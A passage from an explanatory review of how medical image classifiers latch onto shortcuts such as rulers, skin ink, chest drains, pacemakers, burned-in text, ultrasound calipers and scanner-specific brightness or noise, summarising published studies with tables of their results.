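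This result makes every test that inserts an artefact harder to interpret. A changed prediction shows that the network is sensitive to the object, but the network may not have learned to associate the object with a diagnosis. Some of the scale bars in Winkler and colleagues' experiment may have worsened predictions without any such learned association. Removing a real artefact from its original image avoids this ambiguity, provided that the inpainting is good.

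### Artefact counts in the ISIC archive

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, combined manual annotations of 4,001 images from ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020, two collections drawn from the archive. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, calculated how strongly each artefact correlates with melanoma in ISIC 2019. A correlation of 1 means that every melanoma has the artefact and no benign lesion does, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no link. Bissoto and colleagues identified most of the artefacts with automatic classifiers, so their figures include some labelling errors.

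The table's counts for coloured patches come from Nauta and colleagues, and its other counts come from Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues. The correlations are from Bissoto and colleagues' training images.

| Artefact | Benign images | Malignant images | Correlation with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame or dark corners | 104 of 2,001 (5%) | 521 of 2,000 (26%) | 0.12 |
| Ruler | 422 of 2,001 (21%) | 586 of 2,000 (29%) | 0.14 |
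| Hair | 958 of 2,001 (48%) | 868 of 2,000 (43%) | −0.10 |
| Coloured patch | 8,973 of 19,298 (46%) | 0 of 2,506 (0%) | −0.14 |
| Gel bubbles | Not counted | Not counted | 0.06 |
| Skin ink | Not counted | Not counted | 0.02 |
| No artefact | 538 of 2,001 (27%) | 268 of 2,000 (13%) | Not calculated |

An artefact can be a very reliable sign of the diagnosis even when the correlation between them is as small as these. In Nauta and colleagues' collection, every lesion with a patch was benign, yet the same calculation gives a correlation of only −0.30, because more than half of the benign images had no patch. The absence of artefacts is also informative, since 33% of the 806 hand-annotated images without any artefact were malignant, compared with 54% of the rest.

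### When the direction of a correlation changes

Most of these researchers associate rulers with malignant lesions. Pahde and colleagues describe them that way, as do Nauta and colleagues, and Bissoto and colleagues report a positive correlation. But Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, citing earlier annotations, write that rulers tend to accompany benign lesions. In their own combined count, though, rulers appear in 29% of malignant images and 21% of benign ones.

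The behaviour of their networks is more consistent with the text than with the count. They trained three networks of different designs and pasted rulers into about 7,500 test images. This changed only 1.9% to 2.5% of the predictions, but between 79% and 97% of those changes were from malignant to benign. Rulers can also have the opposite effect, as in Winkler and colleagues' experiment, where scale bars made the network label benign lesions as melanoma.

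A pasted ruler might lower the score by covering part of a lesion or by looking unfamiliar. Pooling images from several sources could also reconcile the count with the networks' behaviour, as this invented example shows:

| | Malignant images with a ruler | Benign images with a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Archive A | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Archive B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
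| Both together | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Within each archive, rulers are more common beside benign lesions. In the combined collection they are more common beside malignant ones, because archive A supplies most of the malignant images and uses rulers far more often. A network that can tell the archives apart, as Zech and colleagues' network could with hospitals, would lower its training error by treating a ruler as a sign of a benign lesion. One would expect the opposite from the overall count alone. Counting rulers within each archive as well as overall would reveal the reversal.

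Bissoto and colleagues deliberately divided ISIC 2019 into "trap sets", in which the correlation between most artefacts and melanoma reverses between training and testing. At the strongest setting, the correlation for rulers was 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than chance. The correlations for several artefacts reversed at once, so that figure does not measure the effect of rulers alone.

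Coloured patches were an exception, with a negative correlation in both the training part (−0.06) and the test part (−0.32). This would be expected if the collection has hardly any malignant images with patches, because no split could then associate patches with melanoma. Developers who want to test a network on malignant lesions with patches have to make the images themselves, as Nauta and colleagues did.

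### Burned-in text and watermarks

Some text on X-rays comes from metal markers that staff place in the picture before taking it. The rest is "burned in", meaning that the machine changes some pixel values afterwards to display text. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain that this text can record the image's orientation, the patient's position and the time. Their database contains 377,110 chest X-rays from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

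The X-ray machine writes this text onto the image before sending it to the hospital's archive, so the archive never receives an unmarked version. Developers can fill in the pixels under the letters with plausible values, but they cannot recover the originals. The loss matters little when the text sits in a black corner of the image, but much more when it covers part of a lung.

Removing text to protect privacy can leave text that a classifier could use as a shortcut. Johnson and colleagues used software that detected text by its strong contrast and uniform brightness, then covered dates and patient identifiers with black rectangles. They deliberately kept information useful to radiologists, such as orientation. Reviewers checked 6,900 of the cleaned images and found no identifying information, but some of the text that made them hesitate named a hospital location, such as "MICU" (medical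 intensive care unit). A network could use that label as a sign of severe illness. The black rectangles are also new artefacts, and their size and position still show where the text was.

A network could infer which device produced an image from the position of its text, without recognising any letters. According to Clunie and colleagues, each device puts its text in predictable places, so older privacy software often located text with templates matched to the manufacturer, model and image size. A watermark or logo can also act as a shortcut by revealing where the image came from.

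The endoscopy dataset *HyperKvasir* also includes videos with information superimposed on the left of the frame. *SuperPoint features in endoscopy* (2022) masks out this information before analysis. Pahde and colleagues used artificial timestamps that imitate those added by real devices, so their experiment does not show that the real overlays in HyperKvasir correlate with any diagnosis.

### Text and calipers in ultrasound

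Burned-in text is unusual in many kinds of medical image but very common in ultrasound. Clunie and colleagues attribute this to the long practice of capturing the machine's video output instead of its digital data. Operators add much of the text when they freeze the picture to label it and place calipers.

The operator's text on an ultrasound image can contain the correct label. *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024) detected the pauses in recorded examinations, read the text on the frozen frames with character-recognition software, and used it to label each frame by view. A classifier trained on those annotated frames would have the correct label printed on its input.

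Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, measured how text and calipers affect classification. They trained a network on 2,830 third-trimester scans, all with these marks, to classify each as a standard view of the head, abdomen or femur, or as something else. Over ten repetitions, the network averaged 97.0% accuracy on new images with the marks and 85.6% on images without them.

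The unmarked images were also of lower quality, because operators annotate the pictures they intend to use. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, head images averaged 3.8 with marks and 2.9 without. To separate the two causes, Mikolaj and colleagues erased the marks from the training images and retrained the network. Its accuracy on unmarked images rose to as much as 93.8%. The marks therefore explain about 8 of the 11 percentage points, and the lower quality may explain the rest.

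Adding some unmarked images to the training set helped much less. When 23% of the training images had no marks, accuracy on unmarked images was 87.4%. Most of the training images still had marks, and relying on them still reduced the training error.

Segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ pixel by pixel, might seem safe from this problem. A caliper can reveal which organ is in the picture, but it does not trace the organ's edge. Lin and colleagues tested this assumption with 3,775 scans showing 13 structures in four views. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so that 100% is a perfect match. They tested the network on marked images and again after painting out the marks. They also recorded how much its outline changed in 110 videos while an operator added text and calipers to a frozen frame:

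| View | Dice score, marks present | Dice score, marks painted out | Agreement between outlines before and after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| Fetal abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% |
| Fetal femur | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Mother's cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% |

The drops of 2 to 6 percentage points are smaller than those in most classification experiments, perhaps because the network still needs the anatomy to draw an outline. Lin and colleagues argue that the main danger is that the network will miss an organ in an image without calipers, because it has learned to associate calipers with structures to outline.

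The videos provide evidence that does not depend on painting out the marks, which might have damaged the images. The unmarked frames at the start were real, and the anatomy in the frozen picture did not change, so a perfectly stable network would have shown 100% agreement. A network trained on images without marks came much closer, with agreement between 95.4% and 98.5%. The problem would matter most in a tool that highlights organs during a live scan, because the operator has not yet added calipers.

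Lin and colleagues observed in 2024 that removing calipers was not a standard step before training segmentation networks on fetal ultrasound. Some developers of classifiers now remove them. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025), which concerns a fluid-filled swelling in the fetus, describes cropping out patient details and painting over coloured text, icons and calipers before training. The method finds marks by their colour, so it could miss white or grey text inside the scan.

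### Arrows and labels in medical exam questions

Drawn marks can also distort exam-style tests of general-purpose AI models. In a 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues screened 13,940 images from six collections of medical exam questions and found 5,645 instances of leftover text and 4,970 drawn marks or overlays. In 65 high-risk cases, text revealed the answer or strongly narrowed it down, and only 15 of these could be repaired directly.

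Wang and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to select suitable questions for the experiment in which they erased drawn hints from 200 images. They edited only a small crop of each image, pasted it back, and checked that the edits had preserved the medical content. Doctors judged 45 of 46 sampled edits to be valid. Each model then answered the questions ten times with the hint and ten times without it. Even the more affected models lost only a modest amount of accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 percentage points, and the smallest version of Qwen3.5 lost 3.20.

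Even when these two models used the hint in their explanations, erasing it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 14% and 17% of cases. Some of those changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Question wording inflated scores much more. Across 13 open models and model settings, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image, so the models could have earned most of their score on these collections without seeing any image.

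A ruler beside a mole helps a classifier because rulers correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, while an arrow in an exam question helps by pointing to the abnormality. If a model loses accuracy when the arrow is removed, the abnormality may just have become harder to find. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same mark can be acceptable in a tool that doctors use after marking an image, but not in a test of whether a model can find the abnormality unaided.

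## Skin ink, chest drains and pacemakers

Skin ink, chest drains and pacemakers appear in medical images only after a clinician has suspected or treated a problem. A network that recognises one of these markers can therefore rely on the clinician's judgement to classify the image, without recognising the disease itself.

The benefit can be large. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, used 6,258 chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Annotators had recorded which X-rays showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and which showed a chest tube, another name for a chest drain:

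| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,082 | 394 | 1,476 |
| No pneumothorax | 627 | 4,155 | 4,782 |
| Share with pneumothorax | 63% | 9% | 24% |

On these images, the rule "a tube means a pneumothorax" would have a sensitivity of 73%, a specificity of 87% and an AUROC of 0.80, without using any information about the lungs. It would miss all 394 cases without a tube. Doctors have already treated the other 1,082 cases, so a classifier could do the most good in the 394, which include every pneumothorax that nobody has noticed yet.

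### Skin ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a blue-purple dye, before they remove or biopsy it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma network that had European approval as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

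The test used 130 lesions, 107 of them benign nevi and 23 melanomas. Winkler and colleagues photographed each lesion with and without ink, so the marks were real, unlike the scale bars they added digitally in their later study. They then cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink and leave mainly the lesion.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 84.1% (90 of 107) | 0.969 |
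| Marked | 100% (23 of 23) | 45.8% (49 of 107) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% (23 of 23) | 97.2% (104 of 107) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the sensitivity because it raised the melanoma probabilities while the cut-off for flagging a lesion stayed the same. The network now flagged the one melanoma it had missed, but it also flagged 41 more nevi. The share of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% (22 of 39) without ink to 28% (23 of 81) with it. Lowering the cut-off on the unmarked images would have had a similar effect, so the higher sensitivity does not show that the network became better at recognising melanoma.

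The ink lowered the AUROC, which shifting every score by the same amount would not do. Among the 2,461 possible pairings of one of the 23 melanomas with one of the 107 nevi, the network ranked the nevus higher in about 76 without ink and about 192 with it. It still ranked the melanoma higher in most pairs, so a higher cut-off could recover some of the lost specificity, as with some of the scale bars, but only in a clinic that inked every lesion.

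The study included only 23 melanomas, and the rise in sensitivity depends on a single one. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 79% to 99.2% for unmarked images and from 85.7% to 100% for marked ones. The study therefore can't show that ink helps the network find melanomas, and the network could still miss one marked melanoma in seven. The fall in specificity is much more certain because it rests on 107 nevi and the two confidence intervals (76.0% to 89.8% unmarked, 36.7% to 55.2% marked) are far apart.

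The cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it reached 97.2%. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin and anything else in it, and probably made the lesion larger in the network's input. A person had also decided where the lesion was. Comparing marked and unmarked photographs is therefore the better way to measure the ink's effect.

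Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network associated ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. Their heatmaps linked the blue marks to the false alarms but can't show why the network responded to the marks. Ink had almost no correlation with melanoma in the ISIC 2019 images that Bissoto and colleagues analysed, although the device's training images may have differed. Colour is another possible explanation, since dermatologists treat blue-grey areas inside a lesion as a warning sign, and a network might respond similarly to blue dye.

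In this experiment every lesion received ink, so the ink was unrelated to the diagnosis, whereas in a clinic the two are related. If a doctor worried about a benign mole and inked it, the network would give it a higher score, which would seem to confirm the worry. A melanoma that the doctor overlooked would have no ink to raise its score. Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding skin markings in images intended for a network.

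Ink can also be informative when every lesion is malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those confined to the surface layer. Its developers kept photographs with surgical markings because they thought the marks were less of a problem when doctors had to remove every lesion in the collection anyway. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking lesions, such as thick melanomas.

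### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or fully collapses. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* reports that it can occur spontaneously or follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure, and that severe forms can lead to respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse if untreated. Doctors usually insert a drain through the chest wall to let the air out so the lung can re-expand. They then take more X-rays to check on the lung, which adds images with a drain to the hospital's archive.

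Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, discovered the effect of drains when a radiologist reviewed examples of errors made by a publicly available copy of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network trained on NIH-CXR14. The radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the network had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found that 80% showed a drain.

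The AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also grouped the pneumothorax images automatically by the network's internal activations, without using the drain labels. In the group where the network made few errors, 84% of images showed a drain, compared with 17% in the group where it made many.

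The classifiers that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on CheXpert also did better on cases with drains. Two data science students with no experience of medical images had labelled the drains, so testing for this problem doesn't always require a radiologist. Increasing the training set from 4,000 X-rays to 24,000 narrowed the gap between cases with and without drains only from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on NIH-CXR14, as expected if the extra images contain the same correlation.

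Some newer models, called CLIP-type after an early example, learn to match images with text. For chest X-rays, the text is usually the radiologist's report. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models without training them further. The researchers measured how similar each X-ray was to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", then converted the two scores into a probability.

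Sourget and colleagues measured performance with an adjusted version of the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUPRC averages precision, also called positive predictive value, over all levels of sensitivity. For a model that guesses, it equals p, the share of X-rays that show the disease. They therefore calculated 1 − log(AUPRC)/log(p), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. If 10% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, for instance, an AUPRC of 0.40 becomes an adjusted score of 0.60.

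Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains. According to the paper's abstract, all the models showed this effect, but in its results CXR-CLIP did not. This isn't good evidence that CXR-CLIP is robust, because it barely recognised pneumothorax, with an AUROC of 0.45 on a separate collection of X-rays.

The models in this test were not trained to predict a pneumothorax label, but they could still have learned to associate drains with pneumothorax from the reports, since radiologists who describe a collapsed lung often mention the drain too. One weakness of the study is that software assigned the drain labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues later inspected five of these images and found overlooked drains in three.

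The size of the collapse is unlikely to explain the gap in performance between patients with and without drains, at least at Rudolph and colleagues' hospital. If doctors drained mainly the larger collapses, which are easier to see, even a network that ignored the drain would do better on patients who had one. But between 72% and 76% of patients had a drain whether the space between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm, between 1 and 2 cm, or wider.

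Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on different combinations of these patients. When they compared pneumothorax patients who had tubes with patients who had neither, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the size of the collapse. When they reversed this, so that only patients without a pneumothorax had tubes, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59. Even for collapses wider than 2 cm, it was 0.55, not significantly better than chance. With all patients included, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.82, about the same as for the rule that uses only the tube.

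The reversed test is deliberately harsh, since few hospitals see only that combination of patients. A second test, closer to ordinary practice, used 563 X-rays of patients standing upright in an emergency unit, none of whom had tubes or other foreign material in the chest. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.89 in its original publication. On the same images, three trainee radiologists together scored 0.96 and three trainee doctors from other specialties scored 0.84, so people could see the signs of a collapsed lung.

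Other networks have done much better without drains. The developers in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and still obtained AUROCs above 0.94. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, compared several systems on one test set:

| System | AUROC, cases with tubes | AUROC, cases without tubes |
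|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| An adapted version of CheXNet | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| Graf and colleagues, one network | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Graf and colleagues, three networks combined | 0.960 | 0.948 |

The single network in the table first crops the X-ray to the lungs. The combined system adds a second network that outlines the collapsed region and a third that examines the parts of the lung where small collapses are most likely. Only 39 pneumothorax cases in the test had no tube, so the figures in the last column could each be wrong by about 0.05. An error of that size could hide a modest reliance on tubes, though probably not one as large as CheXNet's.

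### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

A pacemaker is a small device implanted in the chest to keep the heart beating regularly. Its metal case and wires are among the most conspicuous objects on a chest X-ray. Pahde and colleagues note that pacemakers are more common in CheXpert patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, than in healthy ones. This link is looser than the one between drains and pneumothorax, because a pacemaker treats the heart's rhythm, not its size. It exists because heart disease can cause both rhythm problems and an enlarged heart.

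Radiologists diagnose an enlarged heart by dividing the greatest width of the heart by the greatest width of the chest. A normal ratio is below 0.5. This gives a classifier a clear visual sign to learn, but many hearts are close to this threshold, where a pacemaker could change the prediction. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a radiologist's review of X-rays that two networks had misclassified for this condition. The radiologist judged all the examples shown to be borderline. From these errors, the reviewers got the impression that both networks closely associated pacemakers with an enlarged heart, but they didn't test this by changing the images.

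Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) changed the images in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. They first trained networks on sets of X-rays in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the device. They then tested each network on new images with the same correlation between device and disease, and on a balanced set where the device was equally common in patients with and without the disease.

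| Disease and device | Diseased training images with the device | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

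At 75%, the balanced test shows little or no harm, partly because it averages over patients for whom the device points to the right answer and patients for whom it points to the wrong one. In Kina and Petersen's drain experiment, which used the same 75% share, the network did almost perfectly where drain and disease agreed and worse than chance where they did not.

Weng and colleagues warn that differences in AUROC can't show what causes a problem. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have a certain text label, the network might rely on the text instead of the pacemaker. They therefore used an image generator to remove pacemakers from X-rays that had them and add them to X-rays that didn't, changing as little else as possible. In the network trained at 100%, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 40 percentage points on average, and adding one raised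 it by 26. At 75%, the changes were 14 and 3 points. In the network trained on balanced data, they were close to zero.

The edits were imperfect. Even in the network trained on balanced data, they moved individual predictions by 12 points on average, up about as often as down, so some of the movement in the other networks must also come from the editing. The average shift in one direction is better evidence of a shortcut, and it grew with the correlation in the training data.

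In the network trained at 100%, adding a drain to an image raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 22 percentage points, while removing one lowered it by only 4. If a hospital used such a network, the network's most obvious errors would be false alarms in patients whose drains had already cleared the pneumothorax.

### Are the markers "causally irrelevant"?

Researchers often call these markers artefacts on the grounds that they are not causal. Pahde and colleagues write that skin markers can have "a medical meaning but no causal impact" on the outcome, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the chest drain a non-causal feature. To conclude from this that a classifier should ignore a marker, one must assume both that the marker has no effect on the disease and that a feature with no effect on the disease is irrelevant to diagnosing it.

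Ink doesn't alter the skin lesion it marks, but a working chest drain makes a pneumothorax less likely to appear on the next X-ray. Drains are still more common in patients with a pneumothorax, because doctors insert them to treat it. Of the 1,709 X-rays with a tube in Rudolph and colleagues' collection, 627 (37%) showed no pneumothorax. In some of these patients the lung had presumably expanded again, and others may have had a tube for another reason, such as draining fluid.

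Pacemakers don't normally enlarge the heart, but *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites case reports of pacemaker-induced cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle caused by the device. In a patient with this disease, the pacemaker may have contributed to an enlarged heart.

The second premise fails for all three markers, because evidence of a disease doesn't have to be a cause of it. The thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray is an effect of the pneumothorax, and the irregular border of a melanoma is an effect of the cancer. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes medical image classification as inferring a disease from the visible changes it causes. A rule that excluded features with no effect on the disease would exclude nearly everything radiologists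 look for.

Ink is also an effect of the lesion when a doctor marks a mole because they find it suspicious. Where doctors do this, ink is evidence that a mole is a melanoma. Unlike an irregular border, though, ink depends on what a doctor already knows and has decided to do, which affects when it is useful.

### Should a classifier use them?

The case for using these cues is that they make predictions more accurate. In Rudolph and colleagues' collection, 63% of X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 9% of those without. If two X-rays were equally blurred and only one showed a tube, a classifier that ignored the tube would give both the same probability, which would be too low for the X-ray with the tube and too high for the other. Doctors don't ignore such cues. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about age, a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease that brain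 scans reveal. They argue that a model should use age, and that forcing it not to would make its predictions worse.

The main objection is that the tool often has a purpose other than accuracy on all patients. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, wanted to shorten the time to treatment. X-rays can wait in a long queue before a radiologist looks at them, and a classifier could move the urgent ones forward. If a tool ordered Rudolph and colleagues' X-rays by whether they showed a tube, all 1,709 images with a tube would come before any of the 394 pneumothorax cases without one. The tool would have an AUROC of 0.80 but would delay the patients it was meant to help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

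A second objection is that a network that responds to ink doesn't give the doctor an independent opinion. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and inks it. The network detects nothing in the lesion that would change that estimate, but the ink triples the odds in its output. If the dermatologist treats this as new evidence and triples their own odds, their estimate rises to 56%, even though the ink reflects only their original suspicion.

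Both objections apply only to some uses. A researcher who wants to find every past case of pneumothorax in an archive, for example, has no reason to ignore drains. To decide such questions, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the setting where the model will be used and asking whether the link should still be there. They developed this test for differences between groups of patients, but it suits these markers too. They also show that the same images can be compatible with opposite causal explanations, so the data alone can't answer the question and somebody has to specify the use.

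| Intended use | Should the classifier rely on the marker? |
|---|---|
| Help decide which moles need a biopsy | No. The doctor inks a mole after becoming suspicious of it. |
| Move untreated pneumothorax up the queue | No. The patients who matter most have no drain. |
| Check whether a treated lung has expanded | No. Every patient has a drain, so it can't tell them apart. |
| Find past cases of pneumothorax in an archive | Yes, together with the appearance of the lung. |
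| Detect enlarged hearts on routine X-rays | Usually not. The heart's width is a more direct sign, and doctors already know that patients with pacemakers have heart problems. |

The third of these uses shows that relying on drains can do harm even when patients are already being treated. A network that takes the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung would keep reporting a pneumothorax after the lung had recovered, when the doctor wants to know whether the drain can come out.

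A tool can also use chest tubes as a signal separate from the diagnosis. Graf and colleagues trained one system to detect pneumothorax and a separate network to detect chest tubes. To find collapsed lungs that radiologists had missed, they looked for X-rays where the first system found a pneumothorax, the second network found no tube, and software found no mention of pneumothorax in the written report. They excluded patients with tubes on the grounds that doctors must already be aware of a problem. The method selected 62 of 20,000 examinations, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them.

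One drawback is that the method would skip a patient who has a drain on one side and an unnoticed collapsed lung on the other. But because tube detection has its own output, a hospital can see why the method skipped an X-ray and can change the rule without retraining the pneumothorax classifier.

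## Differences in colour, brightness and noise

Slight differences in contrast or grain can reveal which scanner or hospital produced an image, and therefore how common the disease was there. These differences affect every pixel, and people often can't see them. A developer can't paint over them as they could with a ruler, or use a second network to check for them as they could with a chest drain in an X-ray.

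### Where these differences come from

Almost every step between the patient and the stored file can change how an image looks:

| Step | What varies | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray detector and exposure | Sensitivity, radiation dose | Brightness, grain |
| Manufacturer's processing | Noise reduction, contrast settings | Smoothness, contrast |
| Storage and release | Compression, shrinking, rescaled brightness | Lost detail, range of grey levels |
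| Tissue preparation | Thickness of the slice, strength of the stain | Colour, darkness |
| Slide scanner | Lamp, lens, sensor, software | Colour, sharpness |
| Dermoscope | Colour of the lamp, polarised or ordinary light | Colour, reflections |

Some grain in an X-ray is unavoidable because the beam consists of particles, called photons, that arrive at random. The number reaching each pixel therefore varies even behind identical tissue. Juodelyte and colleagues note that better hardware can't remove this noise, and that many manufacturers smooth it with software to make the images easier to read.

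In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out that curators of public datasets shrank the images and adjusted their contrast in different ways before releasing them. This gave each collection a characteristic pattern of brightness. Most collections don't document these steps or the exposure settings, so the differences are hard to correct later.

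Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The usual dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) attributes colour differences within and between laboratories to staining protocols, the concentration of the chemicals, tissue processing and scanners.

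### Why a network detects what people miss

A network can combine a tiny difference across thousands of pixels. Suppose one scanner makes every pixel brighter than another scanner would, by 2% of the standard deviation of a pixel's random noise. One pixel would not be enough to identify the scanner. But averaging n independent pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so averaging a 224 by 224 image divides it by 224. The average brightness of the two scanners' images would then differ by about 4.5 of these smaller standard deviations (0.02 × 224), which is enough to identify the scanner about 99% of the time.

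Real images are harder because anatomy varies far more than noise does. But a network can learn small filters that respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Anatomy mostly changes gradually from one pixel to the next, so these filters cancel much of it and leave the grain and the sharpness of edges. The network applies the same filters across the whole image and pools the results, in effect measuring its overall grain.

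People's eyes adapt to the overall brightness of a picture. Radiologists routinely adjust the contrast as they read, and they have no reason to study differences that don't help them recognise disease. Even obvious differences can go unnoticed. Zech and colleagues discovered that one department's X-rays had an inverted greyscale only by looking through the images.

### Identifying the hospital from a chest X-ray

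The best-known demonstration is in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), an early version of the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Their network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It was also right for 737 of 771 images from Indiana (95.6%), although it had far fewer Indiana images to learn from.

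To find out which parts of the image revealed the hospital, Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 regions. They used the network's final layer to calculate the probability, based on each region alone, that the image came from the NIH. On average, 35.7 regions per image gave a probability of at least 95%, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions.

Heatmaps of individual images showed that the metal side marker in the corner was particularly influential. Even if developers painted over the marker, most other regions would still indicate the hospital. Zech and colleagues suggest that this remaining signal comes from subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

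This evidence is limited because some regions may have responded to a marker outside their own borders. By the final layer, each region also contains information from surrounding parts of the image. A more direct test would be to remove the marks and train a network on what remains, as a later study of mammograms did.

Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network correctly identified 100% of the images from MIMIC-CXR (the Boston database) and NIH-CXR14, 99.9% of those from PadChest and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. The images still contained text, so this result doesn't show how much the network relied on diffuse differences such as brightness and noise.

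They also tested disease classifiers across the collections. With the same cut-offs, one network trained on NIH-CXR14 had an average specificity of 88% on that collection and 18% on MIMIC-CXR, while its average sensitivity rose from 79% to 96%. It therefore flagged most MIMIC-CXR images, whether or not they showed disease. Differences in brightness and processing could shift scores in this way, but the collections also differ in their patients and labels, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

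### Adding artefacts too faint to see

Juodelyte and colleagues isolated the effect of single artefacts by adding them to images. They trained networks to detect lung masses in chest X-rays from NIH-CXR14 and in slices from CT scans, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into cross-sections. To compare the diffuse artefacts with a localisable one, they also added a small text tag near the upper left corner. They placed it far enough from the edge that the random shifts and rotations used in training wouldn't cut it off.

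**Denoising.** A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves represent broad areas of light and dark, and fast ones represent fine detail and grain. A low-pass filter keeps only the slower waves:

H(u, v) = 1 if D(u, v) ≤ D₀, and 0 otherwise

Here u and v are a wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, D(u, v) is its distance from zero frequency, and D₀ is the cut-off. Juodelyte and colleagues set D₀ to 500, multiplied each wave by H and rebuilt the image from the result. In an X-ray 1,024 pixels wide, the highest possible horizontal frequency is 512, so the filter removed only the finest detail.

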